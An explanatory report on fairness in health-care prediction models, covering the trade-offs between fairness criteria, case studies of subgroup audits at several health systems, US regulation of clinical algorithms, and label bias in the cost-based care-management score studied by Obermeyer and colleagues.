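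Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic about larger gaps in base rates. They counted the combinations of error rates and positive predictive values consistent with Chouldechova's identity. Allowing the groups to differ by up to 10 points on each measure, instead of requiring exact equality, increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

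The clinic can meet the 5-point tolerance by calling 415 of the 500 high scorers in group A, and all 300 high scorers plus 33 low scorers in group B. Sensitivity would be 65 per cent in group A and 62 per cent in group B, the false positive rate 23 and 18 per cent, and positive predictive value 70 and 65 per cent. However, 85 people in group A with a 70 per cent risk would not get a call, and the number of useful calls would fall from 560 to about 507.

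Satisfying the definitions together is also harder when the outcome is less common. Bell and colleagues found fewer workable combinations for base rates of 10 and 20 per cent than for 40 and 50 per cent. This makes sense because the identity depends on odds, and the odds at 20 per cent are 2.25 times those at 10 per cent, while the odds at 50 per cent are only 1.5 times those at 40 per cent. Splitting groups further, for example by race and sex together, can't reduce the largest gap in base rates and usually increases it.

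Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists of people that kept all three measures within tolerance without making the flags less reliable. For a mathematics exam in Ukraine, where the outcome was about equally common among boys and girls, they could find a suitable list of any size. For the Ukrainian-language exam, where the rates were 10.7 per cent for boys and 4.3 per cent for girls, they found no suitable list of any size. Even where a suitable list exists, a real model may be unable to find it, because the search chose lists using people's true outcomes, which a clinic doesn't know when it decides whom to call.

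### Error rates and the spread of risk

One response to the conflict is to decide that some definitions matter more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Smola and Smola suggest that the choice depends on the setting, and that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring. They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the model always fails some comparison not on the list.

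Corbett-Davies and Goel see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then usually apply the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will generally still differ between groups, because groups with different base rates have different distributions of risk.

A group's false positive rate can change even if no patient is treated differently. Suppose 500 new patients who always attend their check-ups join group A, and the clinic correctly gives them very low scores. The clinic still makes the same 150 unnecessary calls, but the group now has 1,050 people who attend instead of 550, so its false positive rate falls from 27 to 14 per cent, about the same as group B's. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with an imagined crackdown on minor drug offences, which would lower the false positive rate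 for Black defendants by bringing more low-risk Black people before the courts.

They also tested the argument on the COMPAS data from Florida, where the rearrest rate for violent offences was 21 per cent among Black defendants and 12 per cent among white defendants. Suppose the best policy is to detain everyone with a risk above 25 per cent. To equalise false positive rates while losing as little of that policy's benefit as possible, courts would have to detain white defendants with a risk above 17 per cent and Black defendants with a risk above 31 per cent. They would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk.

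The scores predicted about equally well for Black and white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, so worse predictions did not cause the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high and low risks together, the false positive rates became equal only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A court could therefore meet a rule requiring equal false positive rates by discarding data, whereas Hardt and colleagues hoped that error-rate rules would encourage lenders to collect better data. The example is a weaker objection to full equalised odds, which also requires equal sensitivity, because scores that poor would probably fail that test.

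A single threshold is a sensible starting point for outreach, since all patients with an estimated risk of 70 per cent get a call. But it is only as fair as the risk estimates. Unequal error rates may come from real differences in risk or from incomplete records, and the rates alone don't show which.

### Mismeasured base rates

The impossibility proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova describes this as a key limitation of her analysis, because court data record rearrests, not all reoffending. In the figures she cites, US police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the measured gap in base rates comes from differences in policing rather than in reoffending.

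Suppose that 450 people in each of the clinic's groups miss their check-up, but the records for group B include only 350 of them. The true base rates are equal, so the theorem does not rule out meeting all three conditions. But a score calibrated to the records would average 0.35 in group B, where the true average risk is 0.45. Better records would help more than any adjustment to the thresholds. Such errors are a reason to check the label, but correcting it won't always remove the conflict, because measurement errors can also hide a real gap between the groups.

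Whether bad labels affect a model's predictions depends partly on how easily the model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a medical imaging experiment in which researchers relabelled 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative. When group membership was hard to infer from the images, performance did not fall significantly, because the model could learn the correct pattern from the other group. When membership was easy to infer, performance fell for the group with the false labels.

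### Why equal performance can mislead

Even with accurate records, equal performance across groups may be the wrong thing to expect. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study the best possible model for a given set of inputs. When the data reflect real disparities in health, even this model will usually perform better for some groups than others. They assume that predicting accurately for every group serves fairness, though they warn against taking this for granted.

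They describe four simple ways in which groups can differ:

| Pattern | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patient characteristics | The risk for people with given characteristics |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with given characteristics | The mix of characteristics |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The characteristics of people with and without the outcome |
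| Presentation shift | The characteristics of people with and without the outcome | How common the outcome is |

The first two patterns apply when the characteristics help cause the outcome, as when a long journey leads to a missed visit. The last two apply when the outcome causes the characteristics, as when a disease causes symptoms. In all four, unmeasured factors that vary between groups cause the differences, not group membership itself.

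None of the patterns guarantees equal performance across groups, even for the best possible model, but knowing which one applies can help an auditor explain a gap. Under covariate shift, differences in patients' characteristics account for the whole gap. Under label shift, differences in base rates account for it, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. In the other two patterns, neither is enough, but differences in the distribution of scores account for the gap if the model is the best possible one for each group.

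Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to test such explanations. The auditor chooses a variable to control for, such as the score, and weights the whole population so that it has the same mix of scores as one group. Each patient's weight is the probability that someone with the same score belongs to the group. The auditor then compares the model's performance on the group with its performance on the weighted population.

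Each patient at the clinic is weighted by the share of patients with the same score who are in group B. That share is 300 of the 800 patients who score 0.7, a weight of 0.375, and 700 of the 1,200 who score 0.2, a weight of 0.583. Sensitivity in the weighted population is 60 per cent, the same as in group B, so the different mix of scores explains the whole gap with group A. If 40 per cent of group B's low scorers missed their check-ups instead of 20 per cent, sensitivity would be 43 per cent in group B and 49 per cent in the weighted population. The remaining 6 points would be due to the same score corresponding to different risks in the two groups.

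The method mostly gave the expected results in simulations. Pfohl and colleagues also applied it to Californian census data, where they didn't know the true causal pattern. For a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, people's characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For a model predicting who has public health insurance, those characteristics generally didn't explain much of the difference, and adding race and ethnicity as an input improved the predictions for nearly every group.

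A bad model can pass these tests. If everyone in group B has a score of 0.35 and nobody in group A does, controlling for the score compares group B only with itself and shows no gap, even though the clinic calls nobody in group B. Controlling for characteristics can miss a model that fits one group's data poorly. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend weighted comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup audits.

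An audit's result also depends on which population it represents. In an analysis of census data, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) kept the records and predictions fixed and changed only the population weights, which changed the measured disparity. The paper reports each group's own rates and the gap between groups, because the gap alone can't show which group's rate has moved.

Selection bias is harder to correct. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on the characteristics that the model uses, the best model for each group still works in the full population. If that chance depends only on the outcome, scores will be wrong, but a given score will still mean the same thing in every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score may mean different things in different groups.

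One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations used selection of this last kind, and its rates can be applied to the clinic. Suppose 80 per cent of people who attend their check-ups stay in the records in both groups, but only 50 per cent of those who miss them stay in group A and 25 per cent in group B. Among the high scorers still in the records, 59 per cent in group A and 42 per cent in group B miss their check-ups, although the true figure for all high scorers is 70 per cent in both groups. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the score overstates risk more in group B than in group A. Recalibrating the scores to these records would make them look fair but create a real disparity. The auditor can't detect the mistake from the records alone and needs outside information about who left and why.

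## How health systems audit a model by subgroup

Novant Health, a system of 15 hospitals in the eastern United States, published an early audit of a care-deferral model with KenSci, the software company that helped build the model. Ahmad and colleagues described the audit in 2022 using data from before the pandemic, so it is more a historical example than a guide to current practice. Other organizations published more of the figures from their later audits.

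### The Novant Health audit

The model predicts who will skip well-care visits, such as annual check-ups. Ahmad and colleagues studied 779,506 patients who had at least one such visit in 2017 or 2018. They counted patients as deferring care if the records showed no follow-up visit in 2019, though some may have gone to a doctor elsewhere. By this measure, 322,667 patients (41.4 per cent) deferred care. The study left out people with no well-care visit in the first two years, who could be identified with a simpler rule, so the audit does not cover the patients with the weakest ties to Novant.

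The paper's performance table compares the model with a baseline that guesses at random, in proportion to how common each outcome is. The table lists an AUC of 0.50 for the model and 0.79 for the baseline, but the column headings are almost certainly swapped. Random guesses that flag 41 per cent of patients should have a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 41 per cent, and the table lists those figures under the model's name.

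With the headings corrected, the model has an AUC of 0.79, a sensitivity of 65 per cent and a false positive rate of 26 per cent. The table also lists a positive predictive value of 72 per cent, but that sensitivity and false positive rate imply about 64 per cent at a base rate of 41.4 per cent.

In their fairness analysis, Ahmad and colleagues accepted any ratio between two groups from 0.8 to 1.2 and any difference of up to 0.1 in either direction. They reported no noticeable differences between demographic or socioeconomic groups, but found differences between patients with and without certain illnesses, including asthma, heart failure and cardiovascular disease.

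### Similar AUCs, different flag rates

For cardiovascular disease, the AUC differed by only 0.04 and positive predictive value by 0.03. But the ratio of flag rates was 1.63 and the equalised odds difference was 0.21. The paper doesn't define the equalised odds difference, but the term usually means the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate.

The paper also does not state which group's flag rate is the numerator in its ratios, but it can be worked out. For cardiovascular disease, the table gives a ratio of 1.63 and a difference of 16 percentage points, which imply flag rates of about 42 and 26 per cent. Patients with the disease made up only 2 per cent of the total, so the rate for everyone else must be close to the overall rate, which is 42 per cent based on the model's sensitivity and false positive rate. Patients with the disease must therefore have had the lower rate,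 so the numerator is the rate for patients without it. The same calculation gives the same answer for the other six illnesses.

The remaining figures allow a rough reconstruction of the error rates:

| | Without cardiovascular disease | With cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 42% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 61% |

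The AUCs can still be similar because each measures ranking only within its own group. If everyone with heart disease scored somewhat lower, their ranking could stay the same, but fewer of them would reach the threshold. Positive predictive value stays similar because those who reach it have about the same risk as other flagged patients. The scores are probably lower because people with heart disease tend to see doctors often, and in this model a long record of well-care visits lowers the score.

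The figures also imply that about 36 per cent of patients with cardiovascular disease deferred care, only about 5 points below the rate for everyone else, while their flag rate was 16 points lower. The model may have underestimated their risk, or its scores may have been accurate and many of these patients were just below the threshold. Either way, Novant would have flagged fewer than half of the heart patients who went on to defer care, and missing a check-up may harm them more than it would harm a healthy person.

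The audit's result would have depended on which measure the auditor chose. All seven illnesses in the table fall outside the limit on the equalised odds difference but well within it on AUC and positive predictive value.

### What the Novant audit leaves out

The fairness table covers sex and the seven illnesses. Ahmad and colleagues explain that they had space only for variables where they saw differences, so the paper has no figures by race or income. This omission matters because their limits are wide enough that two racial groups with sensitivities of 65 and 56 per cent would pass on both the ratio and the difference. In a group of 100,000 patients with Novant's base rate, the model would fail to flag about 3,700 more people who defer care at the lower sensitivity than at the higher one.

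The paper also gives no calibration results by group, which would have shown whether the model underestimated risk in heart patients, and no confidence intervals. The missing intervals are a small problem for cardiovascular disease, since 2 per cent of the cohort is more than 15,000 people, but could be a serious one for a small ethnic group.

The social data are also coarse. The researchers did not have patients' census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, so they used county averages for poverty, unemployment and car ownership. A wealthy patient and a poor one in the same county therefore had the same values. If the socioeconomic comparison used these averages too, it compared richer counties with poorer ones and could easily have missed a gap between rich and poor patients. Ahmad and colleagues recommend finer data, ideally about each patient.

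### The four-fifths rule

Ahmad and colleagues give no source for their range of 0.8 to 1.2. The lower limit matches the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. If an employer hires people from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. They meant the rule as a rough screen for cases that deserve a closer look.

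This test is a poor fit for a call list because it compares flag rates without considering need. In the earlier clinic example, even a perfect model would flag 45 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other, and would fail the test with a ratio of 0.78.

The upper limit of 1.2 is also a problem because, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the result can depend on which group's rate is the numerator. Novant's equalised odds ratio for heart failure was 1.24, which fails, but swapping the groups gives 0.81, which passes. The hiring rule always divides by the highest rate, so it doesn't need an upper limit.

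Applying the range to sensitivity avoids the problem with need but can still allow a large difference in missed cases. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of the people in need in one group and 86 per cent in another. The ratio is 0.91 and the difference is 0.09, so the model passes both of Novant's tests. But it misses 5 per cent of those in need in the first group and 14 per cent in the second, nearly three times the rate. For outreach, it would make more sense to set the limit on missed cases and base it on how much harm a missed case does.

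### Audits by insurance, deprivation and neighbourhood

As at Novant, an audit from the University of Pennsylvania found similar AUCs but unequal error rates across groups. In *Evaluating equity in performance*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues studied a model that predicts death within six months so that hospitals can offer patients a palliative care consultation, using 58,464 admissions to three urban hospitals in 2017. AUC and calibration did not differ consistently between groups. But among patients who died, the share that the model missed was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 7.8). The pattern was similar for patients in poorer postcodes and for those with Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or no insurance on record.

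The model's overall accuracy was nevertheless 5.1 points higher for Black patients. Its false positive rate was 6 points lower for them, and because most patients survive, having fewer false alarms raised accuracy more than the additional missed deaths lowered it. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model worked better for them.

Teeple and colleagues suspect that age explains part of the gap. Age had the second-largest effect in the model, and Black patients were younger on average than white patients. If younger patients are at lower risk, the scores may be right and the gap may come from how risk is spread within each group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect. The calibration results are consistent with this. But someone who thinks dying patients should have the same chance of a consultation regardless of group would still object to the gap.

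The largest of these audits examined SPARRA, a score that Public Health Scotland calculates every month for about 80 per cent of the country's population. SPARRA estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors use it to plan preventive care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, by Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, examined the scores of 4.3 million people and compared the most deprived fifth with the least deprived fifth. People in the most deprived fifth tended to have higher scores, even though they were almost four years younger on average.

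SPARRA was generally well calibrated in both groups, but flags were less reliable among the least deprived, as one would expect if fewer of them scored far above the threshold. Thoma and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 minus positive predictive value, and "false negative rate" to mean the share of unflagged people who are later admitted or die. Neither rate shows what share of the deprived people who needed help would be flagged at a given threshold, which is what an outreach team would most want to know.

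They also looked at why SPARRA missed people. Among those who scored below 10 per cent but were admitted or died, accidents, self-harm, assaults and complications of treatment were over-represented in several groups, including the most deprived fifth. Most such events are hard to predict from health records, so some of the missed cases in deprived areas may be impossible for any model that uses these records to predict.

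Thoma and colleagues advise against changing SPARRA to equalise error rates, because this would make the model less accurate overall, and they favour one threshold for everyone. Their audit did not examine what doctors do with the scores. Scotland has in the past paid family doctors to review patients with scores between 40 and 60, to find people they did not already know were at high risk. An audit of that programme would have to compare groups within that band, because the programme did not target patients with the highest scores.

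### When sensitivity and calibration disagree

At UC Davis Health, sensitivity and calibration gave opposite impressions of how the model treated poorer neighbourhoods. The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for unplanned hospital stays, with flag rates calculated from their other figures.

| Group | Base rate | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
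| Least healthy neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 12.3% | 46.2% | 26.0% | 0.77 |
| Healthiest neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 4.5% | 27.1% | 17.9% | 0.77 |
| Black patients | 8.9% | 13.5% | 51.1% | 33.5% | 0.79 |
| White patients | 4.4% | 8.6% | 39.2% | 20.1% | 0.78 |
| Hispanic patients | 4.9% | 6.8% | 35.1% | 25.2% | 0.76 |

Gupta and colleagues found that, at the same score, people in the least healthy neighbourhoods were more likely than others to end up in hospital, so they need a higher true risk to get a flag. The model's sensitivity was still highest in these neighbourhoods because more people there are at high risk. It would be higher still if the scores were as accurate there as elsewhere.

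The result for Hispanic patients is more worrying. They had a slightly higher base rate than white patients but a lower flag rate, and the model flagged a smaller share of those who needed a hospital stay. The difference in base rates can't explain this lower sensitivity. Hispanic patients also had a higher risk than white patients at a given score, so both sensitivity and calibration suggest that the model underestimates their risk relative to white patients. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap slightly, so the sensitivity gap alone would be weak evidence.

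Gupta and colleagues report in their abstract that predicted risks were too low for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients, but in their results section they describe calibration as slightly better for Black and Hispanic patients. Both can be true because the model overestimated everyone's risk, but less so for Black and Hispanic patients. Their scores were therefore closer to the truth but too low compared with white patients' scores, and a call list depends on that comparison.

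The audit was part of a wider procedure called BE-FAIR, which also covers how staff do outreach. Some patients said other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times of the month. UC Davis also trained staff to collect better data and kept its threshold at 60. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the procedure improved fairness, but they give no figures for who received help before and after the changes.

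### Labels, missing records and staff time

An auditor needs outcomes for unflagged patients too, and waiting for them can take years. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) asked doctors instead of waiting. They audited two models that Stanford's hospital system was considering for advance care planning, in which clinicians talk to seriously ill patients about the care they want. One came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and Stanford had built the other.

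For each patient, a doctor answered the question "Would you be surprised if this patient passed away?", looking one or two years ahead. Lu and colleagues counted a "no" as a positive label. In primary care, they drew up to five recent patients at random for each clinician, so the labels included people the model had not flagged. But doctors can be wrong. In earlier studies, they had expected between 12 and 93 per cent of deaths.

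The Epic model's results differed widely by age. In primary care, it flagged 13 of the 16 patients over 90 whom doctors thought likely to die within two years, but only 2 of the 25 aged between 60 and 80. Neither model performed differently by sex.

Among hospital patients with cancer, the Epic model flagged 27 per cent of those with a positive label. Among those who were Hispanic and whose race was recorded as "Other", it flagged 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. An audit by ethnicity alone would have found a gap but missed how large it was for these men. Two oncologists, both co-authors of the paper, supplied all the labels for these patients. The model may have underestimated the men's risk, or the oncologists may have overestimated it. Lu and colleagues treated results from groups of fewer than ten patients as inconclusive, which ruled out many of their comparisons.

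Each audit took an average of 115 person-hours, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing data took 48 hours, asking clinicians for labels took 24, and organising gifts of chocolate to encourage replies took another 24. Giving and recording the answers took about nine. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat the work in 75 hours, since much of the time went on writing and revising code. This is a modest amount of work for a large hospital, but a small clinic might struggle to find the staff.

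All ten clinicians and programme leaders who saw the results said that subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model. Poor data were a bigger obstacle to routine audits than time. Eight of the ten named poor demographic data as a barrier, and five named lack of access to data.

Missing data affected the larger audits as well. UC Davis dropped 21.6 per cent of its records because they lacked a risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood. Gupta and colleagues found no substantive differences between the kept and dropped records. But they report that patients of unknown race tended to have conditions that make it hard to answer survey questions, and such patients may be hard to reach by phone too. In Scotland, 11.5 per cent of people had no recorded ethnicity, and they were on average about 20 years older than the rest. An audit that leaves these people out could miss a gap that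 affects them most.

### Which groups auditors compare

Few published studies compare patients by socioeconomic group. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI from 2020 to 2024. Ninety per cent compared demographic groups and 19 per cent compared socioeconomic groups. Six studies grouped patients by insurance, five by income and five by education. Fourteen per cent compared clinical groups, such as people with a particular disease.

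The review searched one database for papers that mention "bias mitigation" and covers every kind of medical AI, including image analysis. The share could differ for outreach models, where insurance and neighbourhood are often already on file. The low figure is still striking, because cost and transport are common reasons for missing care.

Mahamadou and colleagues also asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford who might be harmed by three AI tools. The interviews produced eleven groups, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Four came from discussions of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can offer help after discharge. Holding a few interviews before an audit is an easy way to find groups that a standard list would leave out.

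### US rules on biased algorithms

Section 92.210, the federal rule on discrimination through tools that support decisions on patient care, is still in force. It is one of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of those regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the others remain in force.

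Health providers had to comply with the section by 1 May 2025. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce it. The American College of Radiology pointed to changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance on compliance.

The section does not cover income, insurance or neighbourhood. A hospital could therefore meet this duty without comparing rich and poor patients, although a gap by income may also be a gap by race. Illness is less clear-cut, because some chronic conditions count as disabilities under US law. A gap like Novant's for cardiovascular disease could therefore be relevant to the ban on discrimination.

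The government has meanwhile withdrawn a rule that, from January 2025, required suppliers of federally certified health software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they provided with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the data the tool had learned from, its known risks, and how well it performed. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* says the rule was partly meant to let clinicians judge whether a tool was fair, and that certified software supports care at more than 96 per cent of US hospitals.

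In October 2026, the federal health technology office, ONC, issued a final rule, HTI-5, that eliminates these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification requirements and removed 14, but it still dropped the model cards. At the proposal stage, ONC said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

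Hospitals will still have to look for inputs such as race, sex or age, but this certification programme will no longer require suppliers to give them the model cards. A hospital that buys a model can use its contract to ask for the list of inputs and the subgroup results, or run its own audit on local patients.

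## What the model is trained to predict

A subgroup audit compares a model's scores and flags with the label, so it can't detect errors in the label itself. If a clinic's records miss more cases in one group than in another, a model trained on them can score that group too low and still look accurate when audited against the same records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for systematic error in measuring the outcome that matters. It can arise whenever the label stands in for something harder to measure, as when a health system uses spending to measure illness or an AI service uses a reviewer's judgement to measure the danger a user is in.

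### A score trained on cost

The best-known example is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital, using 2013–2015 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for those between the 55th and 97th.

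The developer trained the score to predict a patient's total medical costs for the year from the previous year's insurance claims. Race was not an input. The score was well calibrated to cost for both Black and white patients. At the median score, costs that year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

Checking flag rates would not have revealed a problem for Black patients either. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of the patients above the automatic threshold, so the score flagged them about 1.6 times as often as white patients.

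Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' biases. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted cost more accurately would understate Black patients' illness more.

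To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not reach 46.5 per cent, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was predicting and only moved white patients out and Black patients in.

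### Cost, avoidable cost and illness as labels

There were reasons to use cost as the label. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, evaluated ten widely used scores, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable cost" is the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, and what share of those patients were Black.

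| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model trained on total cost. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding avoidable costs. Since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, even a health system interested only in savings had little reason to prefer a model trained on total cost.

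### The developer's response and later re-analyses

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined illness with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers agreed to keep working with the developer without pay and hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

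In public, the developer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum, was more defensive, calling the researchers' conclusions "misleading" in a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News. Optum said the score was only one of many things a health system should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's health and financial regulators told the company to show that the score, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it.

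The hospital's data allow a test of Optum's argument. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients predicted to be sickest at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. Doctors' knowledge of their patients therefore corrected very little of the bias.

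The finding has held up well. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) argues that equalising flag rates or error rates can harm every group, but accepts that this score had label bias and that better labels can fix the problem in at least some circumstances. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports finding biased algorithms throughout the US health system during work with dozens of organisations.

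*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data that imitates the hospital's records, and converts the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost the same as the actual average of 1.36. But for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the average prediction was 0.78 conditions too low. Half of Black patients' records were in this group, compared with a third of white patients' records. Over the whole sample, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than white patients'. The larger share of Black patients' records in the group explains part of this gap, but even within the group the gap was 0.61 conditions. A model trained to predict the number of conditions had a gap of only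 0.13 over the whole sample.

A health system that has only cost data may still be able to reduce the bias by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 available inputs and the other using 128, which excluded past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients. Of two equally ill patients, the one with higher past spending may have better access to care.

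Another re-analysis, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), found that how accurately cost reflected illness depended on whether patients were enrolled in the programme. One likely reason is that the programme itself adds to spending on primary care and help at home. This difference is unlikely to change the main finding about race, but a model retrained on recent costs would partly learn which patients the hospital had already enrolled.

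### When illness goes unrecorded

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it has a similar weakness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29 per cent of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance.

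*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses data from a national survey that tested participants' blood for diabetes and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. A model trained only on the doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk in every group, and the errors were largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though race and ethnicity were among the inputs.

An audit can miss this kind of error. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups and a model that predicts who will develop an illness within a year. In each group, 200 people score 0.4 and 800 score 0.1, and the clinic flags everyone who scores 0.4. Each group's records contain 80 cases among the high scorers and 80 among the low scorers. Group A's records are complete, but Group B's are missing 20 cases among the high scorers and 80 among the low scorers, many of whom rarely see a doctor.

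| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Flag rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Risk at a score of 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases not flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |

In the recorded data, the model meets demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration within groups. In reality, it misses twice as many people in group B as in group A, and a score of 0.1 in group B means a 20 per cent risk. Adjusting the thresholds to the recorded data wouldn't help, because those data show no gap between the groups.

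AUC can also fail to reveal the problem. In a simulation from *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), a model trained on incomplete diagnoses was well calibrated for the reference group, but the underserved group had 1.33 times as many true cases as the model predicted. Its AUC in the underserved group was 0.71, the same as for a model trained on perfect records.

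Auditors still judge models against recorded care. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* tested a model of Medicaid patients for racial bias by comparing its predictions with recorded visits and costs. That comparison could show no bias even if one group got less care than it needed.

### The care-deferral label

Novant's label has a different recording problem, because it counts patients who had a check-up at another health system as deferring care. Patients who moved away or died before their next visit could get the same label, and Ahmad and colleagues describe no step to remove them. These missing records make need look larger, unlike missing diagnoses, which make it look smaller. Novant may waste calls on people who have already had a check-up. More of those calls will go to wealthier patients if they are more likely to switch doctors, or to poorer patients if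 they are more likely to use free clinics. The paper has no data on visits elsewhere, so it is unclear which group would get more of them.

The timing rule is also unclear. To count as not deferring, a patient needed a visit in 2019 within a year of their last visit in 2017 or 2018. A woman who came in March 2018 and again in May 2019 doesn't qualify, because her visits were fourteen months apart. But she doesn't meet the paper's definition of deferral either, since she had a visit in 2019.

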